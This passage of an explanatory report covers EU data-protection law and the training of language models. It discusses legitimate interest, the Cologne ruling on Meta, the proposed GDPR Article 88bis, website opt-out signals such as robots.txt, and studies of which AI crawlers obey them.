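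noyb's alternative is to ask users for consent. If a tenth of them agreed, it argues, Meta would have enough text to learn the EU's languages. That is a claim about how models learn, and noyb offers no experiment to support it. A tenth of noyb's estimated 400 million European users is 40 million people, which sounds like plenty for German or French. It may be too few for a small language, and people who agree may write differently from people who don't.

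noyb also argues that OpenAI and the French company Mistral have no social media data and still build better models than Meta. This counts against the idea that a capable model needs Facebook posts, but the companies differ in much besides their data, so the comparison is weaker than an ablation. It also concerns one kind of source. OpenAI and Mistral could do without Facebook and still depend on personal data from the rest of the web.

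The proposal suits Meta, which can ask its users directly, better than a company that scrapes the web, for which getting consent is impractical. If such a company could not rely on legitimate interest either, it would probably have no legal basis for most of the personal data in its corpus. That would affect models far more than anything the regulators propose. noyb says a court could order Meta to delete an illegally trained system, and the whole model if European data are mixed with other data. It also estimates that damages of €500 per user would total about €200 billion.

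These groups are also fighting a change to the GDPR itself. In October 2026, EU member states approved a text that would presume a legitimate interest in AI training, which noyb's *AI* (2026) calls "digital expropriation". According to noyb, the safeguards it names, a right to object and a duty to organise compliance, would apply even if the text did not mention them. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Schrems warned that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. He expects large American companies to gain most, because few European ones have comparable data or capital.

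### Researchers and Meta: missing data makes models worse

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of academic and independent researchers, studied how refusals affect the web as a source of text. *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, audited 14,000 websites behind C4 and two other corpora and found that restrictions on AI crawlers rose steeply from mid-2023.

Longpre and colleagues are mainly concerned about which websites block crawlers. News sites, forums and social media account for most of the new restrictions. Sites with advertising or paywalls also restrict crawlers more often, and they tend to be larger, with edited and frequently updated content. Company pages, personal sites and online shops are more likely to stay open. A crawler that obeys every block will therefore collect less text and a different mixture of it. Longpre and colleagues expect the resulting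 data to be less diverse, less representative and older, and to slow the improvement developers have gotten from training on ever more data.

If the developer filters out only a newspaper's new articles, the model still learns from the old ones, but its knowledge of the news becomes dated. If the developer also removes the old articles from data it has already collected, the model learns from neither.

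These researchers think robots.txt is a poor way to express consent. A site has to name each crawler it wants to keep out, and some sites block names that Anthropic says it doesn't use but not the crawler it does use. Others give up and block every robot, which also shuts out the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, whose data more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite. The researchers don't blame websites for refusing, or treat the earlier absence of a block as permission. Longpre and colleagues call academic and non-commercial users "secondary victims" of the conflict between creators and commercial AI companies.

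They propose a standard that lets websites choose which uses of their content to allow. A newspaper could allow search engines but refuse AI training, or allow only non-commercial models, or allow models that credit their sources. It could also protect recent articles for a set period. Publishers might then agree to let some text back into research corpora.

Longpre and colleagues audited websites and didn't train any models, so the harm they describe is a prediction based on the kinds of text that disappear. The prediction also assumes that developers obey the restrictions. They studied the consent of website owners, but a forum's owner may make a different choice about crawlers than its members would, and data protection law is concerned with the members.

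Meta also expects models to be worse without Europeans' public posts, but its argument is about the people who will use its products. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, Fratta (2024), a director in Meta's privacy policy team, wrote that without these posts models would not accurately understand regional languages, cultures or trending topics, and Europeans would be "ill-served" by them. He considered legitimate interest the most appropriate basis for processing public data at the scale needed for training. Meta would leave out private messages between friends and family and the accounts of under-18s, and it had sent more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form.

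The Irish regulator, on behalf of its European counterparts, then asked Meta to delay. Fratta responded that without local information Meta could offer only "a second-rate experience", and so could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for now.

Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the training would go ahead and gave more detail on what the models would learn from the posts: dialects, colloquialisms, "hyper-local knowledge" and the ways different countries use humour and sarcasm. This is plausible, because such material is more common on social media than in encyclopaedias or official documents.

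By then, though, Meta had already launched the assistant in the EU, before training on the European posts it had described as so important. It called the launch successful. The first version may have been second-rate for Europeans, or the posts may have mattered less than Meta had said. Meta compared models with and without the data in neither statement, so outsiders can't tell which.

Meta's own account of its sources also narrows the claim. On a page about its training data, Meta says that public and licensed data provide the breadth and quality needed for "general intelligence", and that posts from its own products make models aware of context. A test of exam knowledge would therefore miss most of what Meta says the posts contribute.

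The legal argument is less convincing. Meta wrote in 2025 that the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 had affirmed its original approach, but that opinion explains how regulators should assess AI models in general. noyb replied that, as far as it had heard, no authority had given Meta approval. Meta has since pressed for changes to the rules. In a speech published as *Can Europe Seize the AI Moment?* (2026), a Meta representative called the EU's efforts to simplify regulation "not yet ambitious enough".

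Longpre and colleagues share Meta's worry about unrepresentative data, but they want to give websites more precise ways to refuse, even if commercial developers lose access as a result. Meta wants to use what its users have published unless they object, and it has a commercial reason to do so, since it holds an archive of posts that its rivals lack. Access to that archive would not help a university that can no longer crawl news sites.

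### Builders: permitted text is enough for a capable model

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) at EPFL and ETH Zurich tested how much a model loses when its developers respect websites' refusals, a loss they call the data compliance gap. They conclude that developers can already train capable models while respecting crawling restrictions, and recommend that they do so. They prefer to remove restricted text before training because they consider this the most effective point to start complying with the law. They attribute the small loss in general knowledge to the many small publishers that make up for the large ones that have opted out, and to other sites that republish the same articles or report the same facts.

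In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) keep a text only if it is in the public domain or its copyright holder has released it for any use. This condition is stricter than that of the Swiss teams, who keep a page unless its website refuses. It excludes Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. The researchers also left out collections whose licence labels they could not trust, because people often repost protected works under licences they had no right to grant. They assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, and they report that the two Comma models they trained on it are competitive with older models trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute.

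Their reasons are partly ethical and partly scientific. Creators rarely agree to the use of their work for training, and developers often pay them nothing. Researchers can only study how training data affects a model if they can see the data, and teams that train on unlicensed text often can't share it. Kandpal and colleagues call their dataset a first step and acknowledge that the question of consent remains open, since an author who chose an open licence may never have thought of AI training.

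Both approaches leave much of data protection unaddressed. The Common Pile contains American court decisions, British parliamentary debates and years of public chat logs, all of which name people, and an open licence does not cover their personal data. If republished articles restore what a model lost, as the Swiss explanation holds, they can also restore personal details, such as the resident's asthma.

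This view is compatible with the researchers' warning, because developers can train a capable model on permitted text even while the open web becomes narrower and older. Shayne Longpre and Stella Biderman worked on both the audit of websites and the Common Pile. But the Common Pile is mostly in English, so a good score for a model trained on it doesn't address Meta's argument about European dialects.

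### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could help to settle.

1. Does the law compel developers to leave sources out? The EDPB's draft tells them to exclude websites that block robots but treats many other exclusions as optional. If good safeguards can replace exclusions, developers will lose less text than the longest lists of measures suggest. In noyb's view, the member states' text would require almost nothing.

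2. Do crawlers obey opt-outs? Longpre and colleagues' warning applies only if they do. A block that a crawler ignores costs the model nothing and does nothing for the people who appear on the website.

3. Does lost knowledge return from elsewhere? Fan and colleagues think much of it does. National news has many reprints and retellings, but the local knowledge and humour that Meta describes may exist in only one place.

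4. Do small experiments predict what happens in large models? Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, and say they don't know whether the loss would grow or shrink with size. Larger models can learn rarer facts, so they may have more to lose when a source disappears. They may also make better use of the copies that remain.

5. Does filtering change behaviour that benchmarks miss? A model could keep its exam scores and still become worse at following slang, recognising sarcasm or describing recent events. Meta and the Data Provenance researchers both expect losses of this kind, while the builders' case rests mostly on benchmark scores.

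## Whether the law forces sources to be left out

European courts and regulators have rarely made language model developers give up training data. In the best-known cases, they accepted delays, objection forms and filters for details such as phone numbers, and none told a developer to leave out a whole kind of website. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping go much further, but they do not bind the courts. EU governments also now want to add a clause on AI to the GDPR that might weaken the guidelines.

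### The Cologne judgment

The main court ruling so far comes from the Higher Regional Court of Cologne. Meta had planned to start training on the public posts of its adult European users in June 2024, but postponed this after feedback from regulators and later announced a start date of 27 May 2025. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May. The court rejected the application on 23 May (case 15 UKl 2/25).

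Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a briefing by a law firm that finds the ruling convincing, summarizes the court's reasoning. The court accepted that Meta's economic interest in developing generative AI was legitimate and precisely stated. It also found the training necessary, reasoning that an AI system suited to Europe's languages and cultures needs broad, representative data from the EU.

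In making this finding, the court accepted Meta's own account of what models learn from the posts. Freshfields does not mention any experiment supporting it, such as an ablation that left the posts out.

The court gave Meta's safeguards heavy weight in the balancing test. Meta removed identifying details such as phone and credit card numbers and put the posts in a large, unstructured dataset, which in the court's view made it unlikely that anyone could identify a particular user. Users could also object to the training or make their posts less visible. The court thought that an average user could object without technical difficulty, and that six weeks from Meta's notification was long enough to decide.

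These safeguards remove short strings of characters from the corpus, along with posts that users hide and the posts of users who object. They don't exclude any kind of source, so what the model loses depends mainly on how many people object and whether they write differently from everyone else.

The consumer group also argued that the posts contain special categories of data, such as health and religion. The court held that a user who mentions their own illness in a public profile or comment has manifestly made it public, which is one of the exceptions in Article 9. For remarks about other people, the court drew on the Court of Justice's *Google/Costeja* judgment on search engines (C-131/12). It reasoned that Article 9's prohibition doesn't apply because training extracts general patterns and does not target individuals, and that a person who wants such data removed has to ask.

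The EDPB's 2026 draft also uses case law on search engines, but it is stricter. Under the draft, developers should filter out special categories of data before and after collection, without waiting for a request. Suppose a neighbour had written on Facebook about the asthma of the resident in the planning report. Under the Cologne court's reasoning, Meta could train on the remark unless the resident asked for its removal, which she could do only if she knew it existed.

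The court found further support in the EU's AI Act. Recital 105 acknowledges that generative AI needs large amounts of training data, and the court concluded that lawmakers did not regard such training as unlawful in principle. It also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The court read this restriction as covering the linking of one user's data across services, but not the placing of de-identified posts from Facebook and Instagram into one unstructured dataset.

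### How far the judgment reaches

The court ruled eleven days after the application, under the standards of injunction proceedings, which allow only a provisional review of the law. The law firm Loschelder (2025) describes the judgment as final, but that applies only to the refusal of an urgent ban. The Austrian publisher Facultas (2025) notes that full proceedings could still raise new points, and considers the ruling on the Digital Markets Act open to question under EU law.

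Other courts may also disagree. IPRspr's *KI-Trainingsdatensatz* (2025), an entry in a German case-law database, records that German courts can hear such a GDPR case when the person affected lives in Germany, even though Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland. The same rule lets courts in other member states hear their own cases. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar urgent application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because it saw no urgency, so the ruling added little on whether the training was lawful.

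The case's bigger limitation for scraped corpora is that it concerned a platform's own users. Meta could notify them, give them a form and let them hide old posts. A developer who downloads Common Crawl can do none of this, so it would need other safeguards to pass the balancing test. Those in the EDPB's draft include skipping websites. The court's treatment of sensitive data also fits a social network better than the open web. People often write about themselves on Facebook, but newspaper articles about them are written by others, so the exception for data that someone has manifestly made public helps much less there.

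A company that can reach the people in its data may therefore pass the test without excluding any kind of source, at least in one court's view. The Cologne judges did not have to decide whether a scraper can do the same.

The judgment did not reflect a consensus among regulators. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, the press reported that Hamburg's data protection commissioner had opened urgent proceedings against Meta shortly before the training was to begin. He gave Meta until 26 May to respond and intended to stop it from training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months. Facultas, however, reports that the commissioner told the Cologne court on 22 May that he saw no legal problem. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but no ban took effect in time to stop the training, which a later Taylor Wessing briefing (2025) confirms began on 27 May. According to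 Facultas, the Irish regulator, which is Meta's lead regulator, considered the plan lawful and decided to monitor the training without taking formal measures.

### What regulators have enforced

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) oversees Meta, X and many other technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its intervention delayed Meta's training by about a year. Freshfields reports that Meta used the time to work with the DPC and other authorities, and added a right to object and technical de-identification. The delay kept European posts out of any models Meta trained in the meantime, but it removed nothing permanently because the posts were still there when training began.

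The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews the regulator's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, including its observations on legal basis, data minimisation and the right to object. As part of this supervision, the Commission gives companies recommendations. These can change a training set without a formal decision, so the Commission's influence is hard to measure from outside.

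In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took X to the Irish High Court over its use of users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of personal data from European users' posts that it had processed for this purpose between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the DPC ended the proceedings. This is the only case described here in which a regulator got a specific set of data taken out of training. The commitment did not cover data that X processed later, and in April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether training Grok on European users' public posts was lawful.

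The Italian regulator's case against OpenAI is closer to a scraper's situation, because much of ChatGPT's training text came from the open web. In spring 2023 the regulator, known as the Garante, stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. OpenAI restored the service after publishing more information and giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million after finding, among other breaches, that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a suitable legal basis. The Garante also ordered a six-month campaign in the Italian media to tell people how to object, but it did not order OpenAI to delete any training text. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

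No regulator in these cases used its strongest powers, which include ordering a company to erase a dataset or a model. Two of the three cases concerned platforms that trained on their own users' posts, so they are little help in deciding which websites a crawler should skip.

Developers may still leave out data because they fear an order. Meta held back its assistant in Europe for months without any formal ban. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that legal uncertainty has hindered AI development in Europe. If so, a list of enforcement cases understates how much the law changes training sets, because it omits the text that cautious companies never collected and can't show how much there was.

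### A clause on AI for the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change, a new Article 88c of the GDPR, was meant to clarify when companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026) explains that the article listed safeguards, including more transparency and an unconditional right to object. The Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9 for developers who don't aim to process special categories of data but end up with some.

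The unconditional right to object would have changed the law by letting anyone refuse without giving the grounds that Article 21 now requires. More people would probably have objected, although a scraper would still have had to find their data.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded with a joint opinion in February 2026. The news service Agence Europe (2026) reported that they favoured the AI clause, provided it came with safeguards. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides from the privacy association IAPP, reports that they saw no need to add legitimate interest as a basis. Both summaries can be right if the regulators thought the clause unnecessary but acceptable. Opinion 28/2024 had already accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interest.

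The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were more sceptical at first. Their first compromise text still contained the clause, and the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi) warned in *The Digital Omnibus* that it risked creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. The second compromise, dated 15 April, removed the clause.

Cyprus, which chaired the Council until the end of June, gave its reasons in the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026). It argued that the safeguards in Article 88c largely repeated duties already in the GDPR, which could create doubt about how the two sets of rules relate. Several governments also wanted to keep the GDPR neutral between technologies. A clause for AI alone might look like a special regime, "potentially prejudging" how companies and courts carry out the balancing test. Cyprus preferred a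 recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) naming AI development as something that may serve a legitimate interest.

Cyprus put this version to the member states' ambassadors in June, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The governments had not agreed on a mandate when Ireland took over the Council presidency in July. In September a leaked Irish draft brought the clause back as Article 88bis. The teachers' union federation ETUCE urged governments to reject it in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), because it would let technology companies train AI on the data of students and educators.

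Governments also disagreed, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify any use of real data, and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia repeated the argument about neutrality between technologies. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark wanted to loosen the GDPR further. Some countries had campaigned for a right to object, and the last draft before the ambassadors' October meeting included a reference to Article 21.

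On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its mandate, with Article 88bis in it. The table compares the three stages.

| Text | Legitimate interest | Right to object | Special categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Article 88c, with a list of safeguards | Unconditional | Exception for data that remain unintentionally |
| Cypriot draft, June 2026 | Only a recital | As in the present GDPR | Exception for AI development |
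| Council mandate, October 2026 | Article 88bis | Article 21 | Exception for incidental and residual data, with a duty to delete what the company finds |

The Council's mandate restored the Commission's clause without its unconditional right to object, so it offers less than the Commission's proposal did to people who want to keep their own posts out of a model.

### Blanket permission or ordinary balancing

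noyb reads Article 88bis as a blanket permission. On its reading, the law would automatically assume that a company has an overriding legitimate interest whenever it trains or uses AI. This would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and things they typed into chats or social networks decades ago. The organisation attaches much importance to the words "in the context of AI", which it thinks would cover almost any project with an AI component.

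Cornelißen (2026) reads the article more narrowly in *Daten-Omnibus*, published on a German website about AI. In his account, it allows companies to process personal data for AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), and the balancing test survives because it is part of that provision. The mandate also requires safeguards and the right to object for all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, another piece on netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) likewise reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis, although he calls that basis shaky.

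The legal argument for the narrower reading is stronger. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest require all three conditions of the test to be met. A clause confirming that AI training can be a legitimate interest would settle the first, but the developer would still have to show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. noyb itself points out that existing safeguards apply whether or not the text mentions them. That also holds for the balancing test, unless the new article removes it.

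But noyb's concern has some official support. In its June note, Cyprus gave this kind of effect on the balancing test as a reason for leaving the clause out. A judge who sees that the GDPR specifically mentions AI training may conclude that lawmakers wanted it to go ahead, much as the Cologne court did from a recital of the AI Act. Developers would then still have to pass the test, but could do so more easily.

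The EDPB bases several of its proposed exclusions from training data, such as directories of names and addresses, on the balancing test. If the new article settled that test in developers' favour, those exclusions would lose most of their legal force. The case for skipping websites with a robots.txt block would weaken less, because it rests partly on data minimisation, a separate principle in Article 5. On the narrower reading, developers' obligations would stay roughly the same. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a commentary on the Commission's version, concluded that the clause "clarifies, but it does not transform". It also called the right to object largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data.

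The exception for special categories could change more. A developer whose filters miss a sentence about someone's health now has to rely on a comparison with search engines that a court might reject. As Cornelißen describes it, the mandate would give the developer an explicit exception if the data are incidental and residual and it did not collect them on purpose. The developer would have to delete any such data it finds or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

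This would make it safer to keep general websites in a corpus. Patients' forums would remain risky, because a developer who crawls one can hardly call the health data there incidental. The wording could therefore still lead developers to exclude these forums, along with the general medical advice in them.

The mandate may also let developers avoid the balancing test. A new Article 25a covers pseudonymised data, in which someone has replaced names and other identifiers but could still trace the people concerned. For a recipient who can't identify anyone, such data would no longer count as personal. A developer might then buy pseudonymised text and train on it without needing a legal basis. This would work better for structured records than for web pages, since a sentence about an asthmatic resident of a certain street can identify her without her name. If the developer passed the data to someone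 who could identify the people in it, the GDPR would apply again.

### Germany's vote and Parliament's position

Accounts differ on whether Germany supported the Council's decision. noyb wrote that the Council approved the text "with the support of Germany and other EU powerhouses", but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's account is more specific about the vote and is probably right.

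A government could vote against the mandate without wanting stricter rules for AI training. According to Ströbele Romero, Germany pressed harder than any other country for further changes to the GDPR. It had halted an earlier vote and proposed exempting certain companies, nonprofit organisations and individuals from the regulation. Rudl reports that Germany also wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the new cookie rules before proposing them, and Cornelißen adds that Germany thought the text gave trade secrets too little protection. noyb may have been thinking of this general push for looser rules.

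The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report. The report largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members of Parliament have since proposed more than 1,500 amendments.

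The two members who lead the work disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she won't compromise on data protection and can't imagine that hollowing it out would make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, a conservative who used to be Meta's head of EU affairs, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. She would also like to include European data in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies at least have to pay for it.

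Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and cannot start negotiating with the Council until it does. Any part of Article 88bis may change in those talks. Until a new law takes effect, developers have to apply the current test, and the EDPB can finalise its scraping guidelines without waiting for the outcome.

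## Which websites opt out and whether crawlers obey

A website's opt-out changes a model only if a crawler reads it and the crawler's operator acts on it. Reputable news sites often refuse AI crawlers, but most other websites don't. In controlled tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers have obeyed a complete block, while ByteDance's has not.

### How a robots.txt file works

Robots.txt is a plain text file at the top level of a website. The local newspaper that published the planning report might use this one:

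```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /comments/
Allow: /comments/rules.html
```

The first two lines name the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl. "Disallow: /" covers every address on the site, so these two crawlers should stay away. The asterisk stands for all crawlers that the file doesn't name. They may read everything except the comments, but they may read the page of rules there because the longest matching path takes precedence.

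A crawler named in robots.txt follows only the rules under its name, so site owners can easily make mistakes. If the newspaper gave GPTBot a separate group of rules that blocked only the photo archive, GPTBot could read the comments that the file blocks for all other crawlers.

*RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues) sets out these rules as an internet standard. If the file doesn't exist, a crawler may read the whole site. If a server failure makes the file unavailable, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. Crawlers shouldn't rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours. Under the standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The server still sends its pages to any program that requests them, so the file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to comply. Ignoring it may count against a developer in the balancing test.

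A new block applies only to future visits, so text collected earlier can remain in training datasets. To estimate how much of this text there is, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sampled pages from popular websites in FineWeb-Edu and checked them against the sites' current robots.txt files. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, had blocked Common Crawl from those pages. The Swiss developers of the Apertus model retroactively filtered out such text.

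### Newer signals

Several newer signals let a website refuse all AI training without naming each company's crawler, but few websites use them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found one such signal, the "noai" tag in a page's code, on fewer than 0.2% of the million most visited websites. Another is ai.txt, a separate file for AI preferences. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for consent and payment on the web, calls ai.txt and similar files "declarations with nothing behind them".

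Cloudflare, whose network serves more than a fifth of web domains, promotes a "Content-Signal" line in robots.txt that lets websites state separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) found the line on 26 of 569 startup websites in October 2026.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardised robots.txt, has been working for nearly two years on a shared vocabulary for websites' preferences about AI use. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has two categories, AI training and search. A website would write "train-ai=n" to refuse training. If two statements about the same page conflict, the more restrictive one applies by default. The working group hasn't agreed on this text, and it had already postponed one of its delivery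 dates from August 2025 to August 2026 (IETF, *AI Preferences (aipref)*). Keller and Thomson also state that the vocabulary does not ensure that anyone follows the preferences.

In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a different proposal, a signal designed by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* keeps the grammar of robots.txt but puts a purpose, such as AI training, where the crawler's name would normally go. A publisher could then refuse all four companies with one entry.

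Compliance remains voluntary, and the companies have promised to start at different times, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Websites that opted out at Microsoft through the older NoArchive or NoCache tags will lose that opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026).

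The new signal governs how companies use content, not whether their bots can crawl it, as TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains. A search crawler may still fetch the page, but the company must then keep it out of its training data. This suits publishers who want people to find them, but it is harder to check than a ban on crawling, because publishers can see in their server logs whether a crawler came but not what the company did with the text.

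Common Crawl (2025) has published a registry of every legal opt-out request it has received from publishers, because many users of its data didn't know about the requests. A developer could use the registry to filter pages already archived in older snapshots.

### How many websites refuse

The audit by Longpre and colleagues covered the first wave of refusals, which followed OpenAI's announcement of GPTBot in August 2023. They took the 2,000 websites that contributed the most tokens to each of three corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), about 3,950 sites in all, and added a random sample of 10,000. From the Internet Archive they collected monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They listed crawlers run by AI developers and web archives, and counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one of those crawlers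 from the whole site.

About 1% of the tokens in the three corpora were restricted in mid-2023, rising to 5–7% by April 2024. In C4, the restrictions covered an estimated 5% of all tokens and 28% of those from the largest, most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

The 28% figure overstates what any single company would lose by obeying the rules addressed to it. Among C4's largest sources, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. The 45% figure is limited because it depends on terms of service, which most crawlers don't process, though those terms can still count in the balancing test.

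Later counts suggest that news publishers mostly decided early whether to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) tracked reputable news sites through archived robots.txt files. The share blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the share blocking GPTBot barely changed, from 52.8% to 52.5%, while the share blocking Anthropic's ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42.2%. Much of the later growth therefore came from publishers adding crawlers to their existing blocklists.

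Refusals are much rarer across the wider web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's CCBot, while 4.0% blocked Google's ordinary search crawler.

The most recent figures are higher, but they come from a vendor's blog. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, reports that 12.8% of 4,261 robots.txt files disallowed GPTBot on 5 October 2026 and 21.5% of 4,468 did on 30 November. Hundreds of website owners are unlikely to have independently decided to block GPTBot within those eight weeks. A large hosting or security company could have changed a default setting, or Cloudflare may have scanned a different mix of sites.

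Longpre and colleagues predicted that robots.txt files would restrict another 2–4% of all tokens by April 2025. The later counts can't confirm this because they tally websites rather than tokens, so a national newspaper has the same weight as a small shop.

### Which crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots obeyed robots.txt on websites at Duke, their own university. They recorded 3.9 million requests to 36 sites over 40 days in February and March 2025, and analysed 130 bots that identified themselves by name. As an experiment, they also changed the robots.txt file on one busy site every two weeks. The first version closed only three pages. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third limited most bots to one directory, and the fourth closed the whole site to them. At the university's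 request, eight bots, including Google's and Bing's search crawlers, kept their access throughout.

The researchers scored each bot by the share of its requests that followed the rule. When the whole site was closed, only requests for the robots.txt file counted as compliant. On average, bot categories scored 62% for the delay, 31% for the single directory and 26% for the closed site. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules.

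The crawlers that collect AI training data are an exception to that conclusion. As a group they scored 56%, 35% and 77%, so they obeyed the strictest rule best. The table shows some individual AI bots.

| Bot | Operator and purpose | 30-second delay | One directory | Site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | 48% | 100% | 100% |
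| Bytespider | ByteDance, training | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon, AI search | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, AI search | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, fetching pages for users | 91% | 13% | 100% |

The last column matters most for publishers' opt-outs. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that when reputable news sites name an AI crawler in robots.txt, they block it from the whole site in 98% of cases. GPTBot's poor result for the single directory is hard to explain, but few publishers block it from only one directory.

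ByteDance had never promised that Bytespider would respect robots.txt. An earlier, smaller study by Liu and colleagues, summarised by Kim and colleagues, observed Bytespider and six other AI bots. The operators of the other six had promised that their bots would obey robots.txt, and the bots did. Kim and colleagues give individual results for 26 bots, but not for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, drawing on both studies, count Common Crawl among the operators that comply.

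A single university website can't represent the whole web, and server logs don't reliably identify bots, which can give false names. Nearly all requests under GPTBot's name came from Microsoft's network, but a few came from elsewhere and may have been impostors. Other scrapers give no recognisable name. Many of them use automated browsers, which scored 1% when the site was closed. If a developer collected text this way, or bought it from someone who did, the good record of its official crawler would be weak evidence that its training data respected opt-outs.

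Some bots also read a new rule late or never. In the experiments with the single directory and the closed site, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked it within a week.

TollBit, which sells AI firms licensed access to websites, found in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. This doesn't necessarily mean that training crawlers ignored robots.txt more often, because the mix of bots was changing. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by around 15%, while visits by bots that look up pages to answer questions rose by around 33%, according to TollBit data in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

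TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026 cover page fetchers, bots that load a page when a user asks a chatbot something. PPC Land (2026) reports that about 15% of these bots reached pages that European websites had closed to them. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. In December 2025 OpenAI removed a commitment to robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, and it now says the rules may not apply because a person asked for the page. The bot's perfect score at Duke is therefore out of date. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, while Anthropic says that all its bots respect robots.txt.

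Page fetchers such as ChatGPT-User don't collect text for training. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, a fetched page could enter the corpus as part of a chat, even though the website had blocked GPTBot.

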